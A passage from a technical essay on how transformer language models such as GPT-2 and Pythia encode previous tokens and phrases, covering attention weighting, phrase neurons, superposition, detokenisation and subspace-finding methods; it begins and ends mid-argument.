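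How much this matters depends on the spread of the kernel. If we treat the tokens as independent draws, the variance of the denominator is Σk(i)² times the variance of f. The denominator's standard deviation is then a tenth of f's with a spread of 100 tokens, and two thirds of f's with a spread of 2.3 tokens. So within any one kind of text, the denominator is almost constant for heads that average over a long stretch, but not for heads that attend to a few neighbours. This is a slight drawback for the additive view, because the formula with fixed matrices works best for the heads that keep the least information about order.

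Gibson used the near-constant denominators to merge the six slow-decay heads, which earlier came up as the heads that write a bag of the last 50 tokens. The procedure in *Positional kernels of attention heads* is to run the model on one representative passage, the calibration text, record each head's denominator, and treat it as a constant from then on. Gibson also fixes the current token to "the". Each head then contributes a fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary. Since the six kernels are nearly the same, we can add up the six vectors for each token x to get a single one, u(x), and the combined output of the heads is

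Σ_i k(i)·u(x(i))

Gibson calls u(x) an extended embedding. If the extended embeddings were at right angles to one another and the kernel were flat, this sum would be an exact bag of words, the list of word counts that simple text classifiers use.

The approximation is rough but usable. Head 6 gives more weight to keywords and head 8 to very common words, so their denominators vary the most between passages. Gibson estimates an error of at most about 25 percent for the worst heads in ordinary prose, and much less for the others. Gibson also predicted the activations of neurons in the first MLP without running the model on the text. In one typical example, a neuron that fires on religious texts, the predictions followed the overall shape of the real activations and tended to match when the neuron fired, but individual values were off by about 0.5. This result supports the claim that the six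 heads supply a summary of the context, but the bag of tokens may still miss a good deal of detail.

Of the 3,072 neurons in the first MLP, about 100 can receive a contribution above 5 from a single token through this circuit. Most of these respond to a topic, a language or a sentiment, such as cooking or medieval text. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, with British spellings raising its activation and American ones lowering it. The texts that activate it most strongly are price lists full of pound signs, so some automated labelling methods that use only the top-activating texts mislabel it as a neuron about money. Neuron 1121 gets +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one, so it can roughly track whether a bracket is still open even though the sum contains very little information about token order. A later paper by Gibson describes hundreds of first-layer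 neurons of this general kind, including some that never activated on the calibration text.

All these neurons add up evidence from many tokens, so they work even if no single token can be recovered. Phrase recognition is more demanding, because it depends on particular tokens in a particular order.

### How a sum can keep order

A head that gives two tokens equal weight loses their order, even though each token's position vector passes through the OV circuit with it. The head adds up all the token parts and all the position parts, and swapping the two tokens changes neither total, so the result doesn't indicate which token was at which position.

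When the weights are unequal, as in Svete and Cotterell's single-head construction, the size of a token's contribution depends on its position. If "dog bites" comes just before the current token, the look-back-two head's position-only weights give 0.59·dog + 0.28·bites, while "bites dog" gives 0.28·dog + 0.59·bites. A later layer can distinguish the phrases by comparing the two sizes. However, the two sums have a cosine of 0.77 even if the vectors for "dog" and "bites" are at right angles, and this similarity can cause false matches between reordered phrases.

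Unequal weights are enough to distinguish sequences in which all the tokens are different. But a token that occurs twice contributes the sum of two weights, which may equal another token's total. Suppose the weights are 1 for the nearest token, 2 for the next and 3 for the furthest. Then "yes no no" gives "yes" a total of 3 and "no" a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and "no yes yes" gives the same totals. To prevent this, no two sets of weights may have the same total.

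The weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on have this property, because every whole number can be written in binary in only one way. In "the cat the", if the weights are 4, 2 and 1 from the oldest token to the newest, "the" has a total of 4 + 1 = 5 and "cat" has 2. In binary, these totals are 101 and 010, and the 1s mark the positions where each token occurred.

### Weights that work like binary digits

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, built a full transformer that uses this encoding. Their task is essentially the one for which Varre and colleagues used a separate head for each distance, where k is the number of earlier tokens that matter. Rajaraman and colleagues trained transformers with one head per layer and found that two layers could learn the task for k = 4 and three layers for k = 8, the largest value they tried, so the task does not require a separate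 head for each distance.

In their construction, a single head in the first layer gives geometric weights to the last k tokens. An attention head can do this easily because the softmax exponentiates the scores. If the score rises by ln 2, about 0.69, with each step back, the weight doubles. For three tokens, the weights from the most recent to the earliest are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, or about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57.

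The look-back-two head's position-only weights of 0.10, 0.28 and 0.59 are close to these, although they are assigned to the distances in a different order. This is probably a coincidence, since many peaked patterns look similar. Still, those weights would preserve order even when tokens repeat, because their eight possible sums are all at least 0.10 apart.

Reading the sum back requires a nonlinear step. If the vocabulary has only two tokens, 0 and 1, then only a single number in the head's output varies with the text. That number might be 5 when the last three tokens are 1, 0, 1. It determines all three tokens, but no linear function of it gives the middle one. Rajaraman and colleagues used a version of this limit to prove that, in an attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer, the second layer cannot reliably pick out the earlier places where the last four tokens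 occurred if the first layer's attention depends only on position. Their trained two-layer model, which had an MLP and layer normalisation in each layer, did learn this four-token task.

Layer normalisation helps because attention compares vectors by their dot product, which is large for long vectors whether or not they match. Suppose the last three tokens are "the cat the", and a head compares their sum with the sums from three earlier places in the text, using weights of 4, 2 and 1 from oldest to newest:

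| Earlier context | Totals for "the" and "cat" | Dot product with (5, 2) | Dot product after scaling both to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat the | (5, 2) | 29 | 1.00 |
| the the cat | (6, 1) | 32 | 0.98 |
| the the the | (7, 0) | 35 | 0.93 |

Scaling the vectors to length 1 moves the true match from last place to first. It will always come first, because the dot product of two such vectors is 1 minus half their squared distance. Scaling also cannot make two different sums identical, because one would have to be a multiple of the other, which is impossible when the totals always add up to 7.

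Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, rather than simply scaling the vector to length 1. To handle this, the construction stores every vector next to its own negative. The mean is then zero, so dividing by the standard deviation is the same as scaling to length 1, up to a constant factor.

The construction needs high numerical precision. In the table, the true match scores only 0.02 higher than the next candidate. The full proof uses powers of 3 instead of 2, with the largest weight on the oldest token, so that a mismatch at one position always outweighs all positions with smaller weights combined. Even so, the proof guarantees only that the scaled sums for two different contexts are at least 3⁻ᵏ apart, which is one part in 6,561 for k = 8. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that the number of bits needed per parameter grows in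 proportion to k. The construction also gives each token its own coordinate in several blocks of the vector, which would take about 300,000 dimensions for GPT-2's vocabulary.

The construction proves that one head can preserve the order of several tokens, but it is weaker evidence about what trained models do. Rajaraman and colleagues offer it as a partial explanation for their results and do not show that the trained models contain geometric weights. For larger k, they found that attention in the first layer depended somewhat on the tokens, whereas in the construction it depends only on position.

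### How many tokens survive in 64 dimensions

In a real model, the token vectors do overlap. The earlier calculation with random directions in 64 dimensions used equal weights, and we can repeat it with the look-back-two head's. If M gives every token a random direction of length 1, the head writes

v = M(0.59·b + 0.28·a + 0.10·c)

The dot product of v with the vector for each of the three tokens is roughly that token's weight. For every other token, the dot product varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125, times the length of v. That length is √(0.59² + 0.28² + 0.10²) = 0.66, so the standard deviation is 0.083.

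The largest of N chance scores is, on average, at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. For N = 50,000 this is 4.65, so the best wrong token scores at most 0.38 on average. In practice its score would be around 0.33, but the same tokens would survive.

| Token | Its score | Best wrong score in the full sum | Best wrong score after subtracting the heavier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two back | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
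| One back | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Three back | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.06 |

Only the token two back stands out in the full sum. About a dozen wrong tokens typically score higher than the previous token, and more than 5,000 score higher than the token three back. If grammar and topic had already narrowed the possibilities to about 300, the previous token would usually score highest. The token three back would not reliably score higher than even one wrong token.

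The last column shows the result of removing the strongest token first. Once we have identified b, we subtract 0.59 times its vector. The remainder is shorter, with a length of 0.30, so the chance scores shrink and the previous token stands out. After we subtract that token as well, the token three back stands out too. The sum contained enough information to identify all three tokens, but a single round of dot products was a poor way to extract it.

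This procedure depends on the weights falling off steeply. If each weight is a fixed fraction of the next larger one, the procedure works as long as that fraction is below about 0.8. If the weights are equal, it fails at the first step once the sum contains four or five tokens, because none of them stands out. The look-back-two head's weights become more equal once its input includes token embeddings, so the table probably overstates how well the procedure works for that head. The calculation also assumes that no other component writes to the same 64 dimensions. Such writes would add noise, and it would not take much to obscure a contribution of weight 0.10.

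It is also unclear how well a transformer could do the subtraction. It would first have to identify the strongest token, which takes a nonlinear step, and GPT-2 small has only 3,072 neurons in each MLP for a vocabulary of about 50,000. Removing a token is much easier if the residual stream also holds its embedding separately. Rajaraman and colleagues use this in another of their constructions, which has more layers and no MLPs. A head attends equally to the current and previous tokens and writes the sum of their embeddings next to the current token's own embedding. A linear map can then subtract the current token's embedding from the sum, leaving the previous token's, without identifying either token.

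Real models could do the same, because the current token's embedding is in the residual stream from the start. If a head's weight on the current token is fairly steady, a later layer can linearly compute what that token added to the head's sum and subtract it. A sharp previous-token head could help remove the previous token's contribution in the same way, but only roughly, because two heads usually read different directions of the embedding. When attention-head superposition spreads a computation over several heads with different weights, later layers also have several sums to use, which may be easier to decode together than separately.

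### Crowding in a three-dimensional subspace

In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found an early case of interference in a small shared space in GPT-2 small. They suspected that the attention heads that steer a later head away from a repeated name do the same for items in a list, and that a lack of room in that space might explain why the model does badly on long lists.

The researchers gave the model a list of objects to buy, followed by a sentence that named all but one of them in a shuffled order, and the model had to supply the missing one. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The heads attended to all the repeated objects. The heads' three most important output directions span a three-dimensional subspace. The researchers set the activation in this subspace to each point on a grid in turn and recorded which object the later head attended to most.

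For short lists, the space divided neatly by object, with the first and last objects each in its own region and the others in wedges between them. Each additional object made the wedges narrower, and they began to break up at about nine or ten objects.

The model also did not fully use the space available. When Merullo and colleagues moved the activation to the region for the correct object, accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64 to 86 percent. On eight-object lists it reached about 51 percent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists. The gains were smaller for longer lists, as expected if the regions themselves were running out of room.

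The limit of nine or ten is weak evidence of how many neighbouring tokens fit into a 64-dimensional write subspace, because specifying a place in a ten-item list takes far less information than specifying a token. But it is a measured case of a trained language model becoming less accurate as it packs more alternatives into a fixed subspace. Merullo and colleagues also found low-dimensional channels between heads in Pythia-160m, which is from a different model family, so these channels are not unique to GPT-2.

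## The view that particular phrases have their own directions

"Social security" usually refers to a government benefits programme, a meaning that "social" and "security" don't convey separately. According to the phrase view, the residual stream has a direction for "social security" in addition to the directions for the two words, and the model adds this direction whenever the phrase occurs. The direction belongs to the joint term g because no sum of separate contributions from the two words can produce it.

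A separate direction for a phrase helps the model predict the next token. Apart from layer normalisation, the unembedding is linear, so if the vector after "social security" is a sum of one part from each word, each possible next token's score is also a sum of one number from each word. Suppose "benefits" should score 6 points higher after "social security" than it otherwise would. If each word contributes 3 points, "benefits" also gets 3 extra points after "airport security" and "social media", which multiplies its odds there by e³, or about 20. A separate direction for the phrase can add all 6 points after "social security" and none elsewhere.

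### How a neuron makes a phrase direction

Let s be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. Suppose a previous-token head has already written to the current position, so the residual stream contains s·u + t·v, where u and v are the directions for the two words. This is a purely additive encoding. The kind of neuron in Svete and Cotterell's construction, with a weight of 1 on each direction and a bias of −1, computes ReLU(s + t − 1):

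| Previous token is "social" | Current token is "security" | s + t − 1 | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes a logical AND. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, suggest this as one of the main things MLP layers do. A sum cannot produce the last column, because a sum that gives 0 for each word alone also gives 0 for the two together. (GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of ReLU called GELU, which behaves similarly here.)

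The neuron then multiplies its output vector d by its activation and adds the result to the stream. After "social security" the stream contains u + v + d, while after "airport security" it contains v and a contribution from "airport", but not d. The vector d can point in any direction, including at right angles to both u and v.

So the phrase has its own direction only after the neuron has written its output to the stream. This is easy to miss with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to detect a feature from activations. Before the MLP, s + t is 2 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a probe with a threshold of 1.5 detects the phrase perfectly even though the stream contains no joint term. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that a probe could seem to find a feature for red triangles in a model that represents "red" and "triangle" separately.

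With a bias of −1, either word alone puts the neuron at its threshold, so any positive interference makes it fire. Larger weights and a more negative bias fix this. If both weights are k and the bias is −(2k − 1), the output for the phrase is still 1, but either word alone gives 1 − k before the ReLU. At k = 2, the bias is −3, and interference of less than 0.5 in either direction does not change whether the neuron fires.

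### Neurons for 21 compound words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases in seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took the thousand most common two-word sequences made up only of letters in a test corpus and removed those in which either word had a probability of 0.3 or more given the other. From the rest, they picked by hand 21 whose meaning differs clearly from that of the separate words, such as "prime factors", "living room" and "blood pressure".

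The dataset for each phrase had 2,000 short passages ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. Sparse probes, which may use only a few neurons, were trained on the MLP activations at the last token. For each phrase, many individual neurons almost perfectly separated the passages ending in it from the others.

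The neurons looked much less specialised on a wider range of text. Neuron 111 in the second layer of the smallest model responds to "prime factors", but also to many unrelated phrases and word fragments. Over 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so looking only at those activations would have been misleading.

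In the 1-billion-parameter model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to "social security" and mostly don't respond when only one of the words is present. Each neuron also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations was higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens in the data. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

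The probing scores alone do not establish a joint term. A neuron that computed ReLU(s + t), with no negative bias, would output 2 for the phrase and 1 for either word alone. It would pass the same test, although its output for these inputs is just the sum of the two words' separate contributions. Gurnee and colleagues found some further evidence, in the weights, that the neurons have a threshold in the right place.

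### Why phrases suit superposition

Two features with overlapping directions can interfere in two ways, which Gurnee and colleagues call alternating and simultaneous interference. Alternating interference occurs when only one feature is present and the absent one gets a small false reading, which a threshold removes. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and each distorts the other's reading, which is much harder to correct.

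Only one phrase of a given length can end at the current token, just as there can be only one previous token in Huang and Hahn's argument, so two such phrases never interfere by being present at once. A phrase is also either present or absent, and a neuron can detect it from just two inputs, whereas the model has to infer the language of a passage from many small clues.

Gurnee and colleagues calculate what weights this requires in a simple case, where n exclusive features share two dimensions. Place their directions evenly around a circle of radius α. A neuron tuned to one feature receives α² when that feature is present and α²·cos(2π/n) when its nearest neighbour is. To output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, it needs

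b = −α²·cos(2π/n) and α²·(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

where b is the bias. Both quantities grow quickly with the number of features:

| Features in two dimensions | Radius α | Bias b |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Neurons that read heavily superposed features should therefore have large input weights and large negative biases. When Gurnee and colleagues multiplied these two quantities for every neuron in all seven models, the early layers differed clearly from the later ones. They concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

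This fits thresholds that exclude single words, but the evidence is indirect. The calculation assumes one neuron per feature, so strictly it describes features sharing the residual stream rather than phrases sharing neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also accept that something other than superposition could produce the pattern. They tested neurons for languages and programming code by switching them off, but their evidence for the compound-word neurons comes from probing and weights.

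Using several neurons per phrase also helps the model distinguish the intended phrases from other combinations of their words. Suppose one neuron serves both "social security" and "prime factors". It must have positive weights for "social" and "prime" as the previous token, and for "security" and "factors" as the current one. Because its input is a sum, it also fires for "prime security" and "social factors". A neuron that serves 37 phrases with no words in common fires for 37 × 37 = 1,369 combinations, of which only 37 are intended. Most of the others never occur in text. The rest do little harm if each phrase has three neurons, because "prime security" activates all three neurons for "social security" only if each of them also serves a phrase that starts with "prime".

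A rough calculation suggests that interference in the neurons' inputs limits how many phrases a layer can encode. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons per layer. If we assign 100,000 phrases to three neurons each at random, each neuron is assigned about 37 phrases, and only about 3 percent of phrases share two of their neurons with any other phrase. If a head with 256 dimensions, the size in this model, supplies the previous token and gives every token a random direction, a neuron tuned to 37 previous tokens picks up a typical error of √37/√256, or 0.38, from any other token. This is close to the 0.5 that a neuron with k = 2 can tolerate.

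### Detokenisation

Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and compound words are one example. The Pythia tokeniser splits "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard" when there is no space before it. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that respond to words split this way, such as "Libertarian". They proposed that early layers merge tokens into representations of whole words and phrases, a process they called detokenisation. Detokenisation is the first of several stages in Lad and colleagues' 2024 account of how language models process text.

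To merge two tokens, the model must first bring them together at one position. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied how the first layer of GPT-2 small does this, working almost entirely from its weights. They split each attention score into six terms. One depends only on the two tokens, one only on their two positions, and two on a token and a position together. Of the remaining two, one depends only on the earlier token and the other only on that token's position.

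The token–token term shows which earlier tokens a given current token directs attention to. In head 7, of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the two that score highest for "iens" are " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top three are, in order, " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

To compare the heads, Kamoda and colleagues ranked all tokens by this term for every possible current token, then checked the ranking against counts of token pairs in web text. Their score is 1 if the frequent pairs all rank first and 0.5 if the ranking is random. Head 7 averaged 0.88, the highest in the layer, followed by head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79. Head 1 scored only 0.40, because it attends to earlier copies of the current token, as Gibson also found.

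Head 7 is also one of the three heads whose attention Gibson found to fall off sharply with distance, so it favours tokens that are both nearby and likely partners of the current one. In a random sample of token pairs, its token–token scores ranged from −35 to 31. GPT-2 divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so a pair with a score of 31 gets e^(31/8), or about 48, times as much weight as a pair with a score of 0, all else being equal.

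An attention head makes the encoding depend on a pair of tokens before any MLP, and therefore any phrase neuron, has acted. If the current token is c and the previous one is a, the head writes A(c,a)·M·a, where the weight A(c,a) depends on both tokens. We can split this weight into an average for a and a deviation for the particular pair. The average gives an additive term, and the deviation gives a joint term that points in the same direction as the ordinary contribution from a. The vector at "iens" therefore contains more of " sap" than it would if the two tokens were unrelated, but no separate direction for "sapiens".

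A stronger copy of " sap" does make it easier for a threshold neuron to detect the right pair, since it increases the neuron's input for that pair. Kamoda and colleagues don't follow the information into the MLP, though. They acknowledge that something should reduce attention to neighbouring tokens when a word is a single token and needs no merging, but they did not identify what does. They also studied only the first layer, although detokenisation continues in later ones.

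### What happens to the original tokens

If the model builds a representation of the whole word, it may no longer need the separate tokens. Kamoda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kaplan and colleagues (2024) fed multi-token words to a model and tested whether they could recover the original tokens from a single hidden state in the intermediate layers. Kaplan and colleagues argued that language models have an inner lexicon of whole words, larger than the tokeniser's vocabulary. However, recovering the tokens is weak evidence for joint directions, because an additive encoding would also make them recoverable from one vector.

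In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson, Wallace and Bau trained linear probes on two Llama models to predict the current token and the tokens before it. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes became much less accurate over the early layers. Feucht and colleagues called this token erasure and used it to search for sequences that a model treats as single items.

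Erasure is better evidence for a joint encoding, because a fixed sum would keep each token's contribution. When the stream goes from u + v to something closer to d, the model has added d − u − v for this phrase only. Removing u and v therefore depends on the words occurring together, just as adding d does.

The preceding tokens may still be recoverable from a phrase direction. If the residual stream contains the direction for "social security", anyone with a list of phrase directions can work out that the previous token was "social". But a linear probe for "social" fails if each phrase has its own direction, because the probe relies on one direction that works in every context. Once the separate direction for "social" is erased, a later attention head that uses the exact previous token would have to get it from an earlier position, or from a component that translates phrases back into tokens.

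### A detector for "it is" and similar phrases

Bushnaq and colleagues found a clear case of attention detecting a pair of words. In the second layer of their four-layer model, attention responds to "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is", "seems" or "becomes".

The detector combines a piece of the query matrix that is active on copulas with a piece of the key matrix that is active on "it". Their contribution to the attention score is the product of the two activations and a fixed interaction strength. If each activation is either 0 or 1, the product of the activations is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes the same AND as the threshold neuron without a threshold. When both pieces are active, the head shifts its attention at the verb to "it" and copies information from there.

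The query piece was active on most copulas, but removing it usually mattered only after "it", "there", "here" and related words. It mattered much less after "she", "he" or "they". A second key piece, most active on "there", works with the same query piece to detect phrases such as "there is" and "here are". Both key pieces mostly bring in the same information, partly grammatical and partly about content. This helps prediction because "it is" and "there is" tend to have different continuations.

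The detector covers a family of phrases, including "it was", "it certainly seems" and the end of "makes it seem". Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as overzealous, because a copula late in a passage often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The detector is closer to detecting a copula with an "it" somewhere before it than a particular pair of adjacent tokens.

This evidence is stronger in one respect than the evidence for the compound-word neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the pieces so that removing the ones that don't matter for a given input barely changes the model's output, even in the most damaging combinations they could find. The importance of the query piece therefore reflects an effect on the output and not just a correlation. The researchers did not trace how later layers use the result, and they left open whether a cleaner detector would need a later layer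 or simply a larger model.

### Why correlation with a phrase is not enough

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report "N-gram subspaces" in GPT-2 and in Mamba, a recurrent language model that updates a fixed-size hidden state instead of using ordinary attention. They gave this label to subspaces whose activation correlated strongly with a specific phrase, such as "as a result" or "for example". In GPT-2, these subspaces were spread fairly evenly across the layers. Small Mamba models had most of them in early layers, and larger ones had most of them in the middle layers.

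The criterion cannot distinguish a phrase from its parts. Take 10,000 positions in a text. Suppose the previous token is "social" at 100 of them, the current token is "security" at 100, and both are true at 50. We can calculate how strongly three kinds of activation correlate with the phrase:

| What the activation responds to | Correlation with "social security" |
|---|---|
| "security" alone, whatever comes before it | 0.71 |
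| A sum of "social" and "security" | 0.82 |
| Only the complete phrase | 1.00 |

The first two contain no joint term, yet either would pass a test that requires only a strong correlation. Gurnee and colleagues reduced this problem by including thousands of passages with just one of the two words. Mohan and colleagues describe no such control, and the caption of their main plot refers to unigrams, which are single tokens.

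Their subspaces also appear to be single coordinates of the activation vector, because their method selects 668 out of 768. Individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream have no special status, so counting those that correlate with phrases is a poor way to estimate how many phrase directions there are. A correlation also doesn't show whether later parts of the model use the activation. The results are compatible with phrase directions in both kinds of model, but they would look much the same if the models only represented single tokens well.

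### How many phrases can have a direction

If each of the 2.5 billion ordered pairs of GPT-2 tokens had its own direction, GPT-2 small would need about 69,000 directions for each of its 36,864 MLP neurons. There are about 127 trillion possible three-token sequences.

The residual stream itself is not the obstacle. In 768 dimensions, suppose each of the 2.5 billion pairs had a random direction of length 1. With only one pair active at a time, its direction would score 1, and the best of all the wrong ones would score at most about 0.24 on average. Exclusivity makes storage remarkably cheap. (Other contents of the stream would add noise, so this is the best case.)

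The hard part is computing which direction to add. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish storing superposed features from computing them, and note that the nonlinearity makes interference during computation worse and less well understood. Specifying an independent direction for every pair of tokens would also take about 1.9 trillion numbers, while GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. An additive encoding covers every pair with two matrices. A model can therefore have separate phrase directions for only a small selection of pairs, and it still needs the additive encoding as the input to its phrase neurons.

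Training should favour directions for the phrases where they reduce the average loss most. That reduction depends on how often the phrase occurs and how badly the sum of its tokens' separate contributions predicts what follows. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and its own direction reduces the loss by 1 nat each time, the average loss falls by 0.00001 nats. "Of the" is far more common, but its own direction helps only if it improves on the prediction from the separate contributions of "of" and "the".

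Phrases in which one word nearly determines the other may not need their own direction either. "Angeles" almost always follows "Los", so the embedding of "Angeles" can already contain most of the information the model needs about the city. Gurnee and colleagues' failure to find small sets of neurons for prefixes and suffixes supports this reasoning. They suggest that the token's embedding already contains the information. By contrast, "Michael" and "Jackson" each occur in many other names, and the model's information about the singer depends on the combination.

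The evidence on model size is limited, but it fits the idea that models learn directions for the phrases where they are most useful. Probes for the 21 compound words needed about as many neurons in small models as in large ones, which suggests that even the small models had learned these phrases. Gurnee and colleagues expect larger models to add rarer features. Their sample can't show what share of phrases has a direction, because they chose only common phrases with distinctive meanings. When a pair is too rare or too predictable for a dedicated neuron to be useful, a model still has the separate contributions of the two tokens.

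## Where trained models write the previous token

Phrase directions, position-specific subspaces and additive sums all depend on attention heads copying the previous token into the current vector. The copy may occupy one set of directions, several sets, or directions shared with tokens from further back. Researchers have looked for the copy by splitting up a trained model's activations and by comparing the weights of the heads that do the copying. Both methods have produced much better evidence about the previous token than about the one before it.

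### Searching for subspaces without labels

Huang and Hahn designed neighbour distance minimisation to find subspaces in real models. The method needs only a large sample of activations and doesn't require guessing in advance what the subspaces contain.

Suppose that in three dimensions, three mutually exclusive features have arrows in the horizontal plane and two others have arrows on the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of one horizontal arrow and one vertical arrow, at varying strengths. Viewed from above, the activations fall on three lines, so most have a close neighbour. Viewed from the side, they spread over a plane, and the nearest neighbour is typically further away. Short distances between neighbours are therefore a sign that a split has separated the two groups of features.

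The procedure has five steps:

1. Multiply every activation by an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the space but leaves all distances unchanged.
2. Cut the resulting coordinates into equal blocks. GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates give 24 blocks of 32.
3. Within each block, find each activation's nearest neighbour in a sample of about 410,000, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent to shorten the average distance.
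4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge pairs that come out above a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no pair is above the threshold.

There is also an information-theoretic reason to expect this to work. Nearest-neighbour distances give an estimate of entropy, with shorter distances meaning lower entropy. The overall dependence among the blocks, called total correlation, is

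total correlation = Σ H(block) − H(whole vector)

where H is entropy. Rotating the space doesn't change the last term, so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them less dependent on one another.

The method recovered the groups almost perfectly on the toy network with two groups of 20 features. On a larger toy network with 400 features in four groups, it came close but left some blocks that mixed groups. Some of the subspaces it finds in a language model may be mixtures too.

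### The previous token in GPT-2 small

Huang and Hahn tested the method on sentences in which GPT-2 small must choose between two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", which the model predicts using stored information about previous tokens. Previous-token heads write "John" into the vector at "went". When the model reaches the second "John", induction heads attend to "went" because its vector contains "John", and they pass on the position of the first "John". Later heads use that position to suppress "John", so the model predicts "Mary".

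The researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. They ran the model on the same sentence with the first two names swapped and recorded the vectors at "and" and "went". They then ran the model on the original sentence, replacing one block at a time in those two vectors with its recorded value. When the block contained the previous token, the induction heads attended to "and" instead of "went". They passed on the position of "Mary", and the model's preference for "Mary" weakened.

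They patched just after layer 4, counting from 0, when the previous-token heads in this circuit had written their output but the induction heads had not yet read it. If they had patched at an earlier layer, a previous-token head in a later layer could have overwritten the change.

To measure how concentrated the effect is, Huang and Hahn used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With S blocks, and Δ_s for the effect of patching block s, it is

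G = Σ_s Σ_t |Δ_s − Δ_t| / (2S · Σ_s Δ_s)

The coefficient is 0 if every block has the same effect. GPT-2 small ended up with 11 blocks at layer 4, so the highest possible value is 10/11, or about 0.91. After looking at the distributions behind various scores, Huang and Hahn chose 0.6 as the threshold for a satisfactory result.

A method could score well by putting nearly everything into one large block. They therefore also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's number of dimensions, and again after dividing by its variance. These are the averages over 1,000 sentences:

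| How the space is split | Gini coefficient | Per dimension | Per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Principal components, highest variance in the smallest block | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Principal components, highest variance in the largest block | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
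| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.)

Patching the most effective block, which has 64 dimensions, lowered the score of the right name relative to the wrong one by 3.60, which changes the odds between them by a factor of about 37. Patching the next most effective block lowered this relative score by 0.03. Huang and Hahn tested three other kinds of information, such as the position of the repeated name, and none was as concentrated as the previous token.

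The figure of 0.89 may be slightly too high, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 settings of the method and chose the one with the best average over these same tests. But the concentration doesn't seem to depend on their method. With other settings, clusters of sparse-autoencoder features reached 0.86 on the same test, although that split did less well after the correction for variance (0.54). Patching a subspace can also be misleading if it activates a normally dormant pathway, but Huang and Hahn argue that this is unlikely here because their subspaces are nearly independent.

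This is the best evidence so far that a trained language model keeps the previous token in one place, but it covers only the copy that the induction heads use. If another component reads the previous token from a different block, patching that block could leave the choice between the names almost unchanged. The test also can't locate the token two back, because that token is the same in both versions of the sentence ("When" at the position of "and", and "and" at the position of "went").

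### What the other blocks contain

To find out what a block encodes at some position, Huang and Hahn took the part of the activation that lies in that block and searched about 1.2 million other activations for ones pointing in nearly the same direction, in most cases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The block encodes whatever the matching texts have in common.

At "a" in the phrase "under a different licence", one block matched texts whose current token was also "a", and another matched texts whose previous token was "under". A third matched tokens near position 118, and a fourth matched texts about licences and permission. Each block encoded the same kind of information at other positions.

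The 11 blocks at layer 4 divide the residual stream as follows:

| Contents | Number of blocks | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| The current token and its immediate context | 5 | 512 |
| Previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Repetition of the current token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

Two thirds of the dimensions thus encode the current token and its immediate context. These five blocks encode slightly different information. At the name "John", for example, one encodes exactly "John", while another encodes that the token is a first name and that the context contains more than one first name. One of the five almost always encodes only the current token.

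The previous-token block sometimes encodes two tokens. At "under" in "copyrighted work under", too few texts passed the usual threshold, so Huang and Hahn lowered it to 0.7. Some of the texts that then passed had "work" among the preceding tokens, and others had "COPYRIGHT". They concluded that the block encodes both tokens and that a text with only one is not a close match. At the next three positions, they could identify only the previous token.

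However, the threshold of 0.85 makes a weaker second token hard to see. Suppose the block contains the previous token at strength α₁ and the one before it at strength α₂, in orthogonal directions. If another text has the same previous token but a different token two back, the cosine between the two activations is

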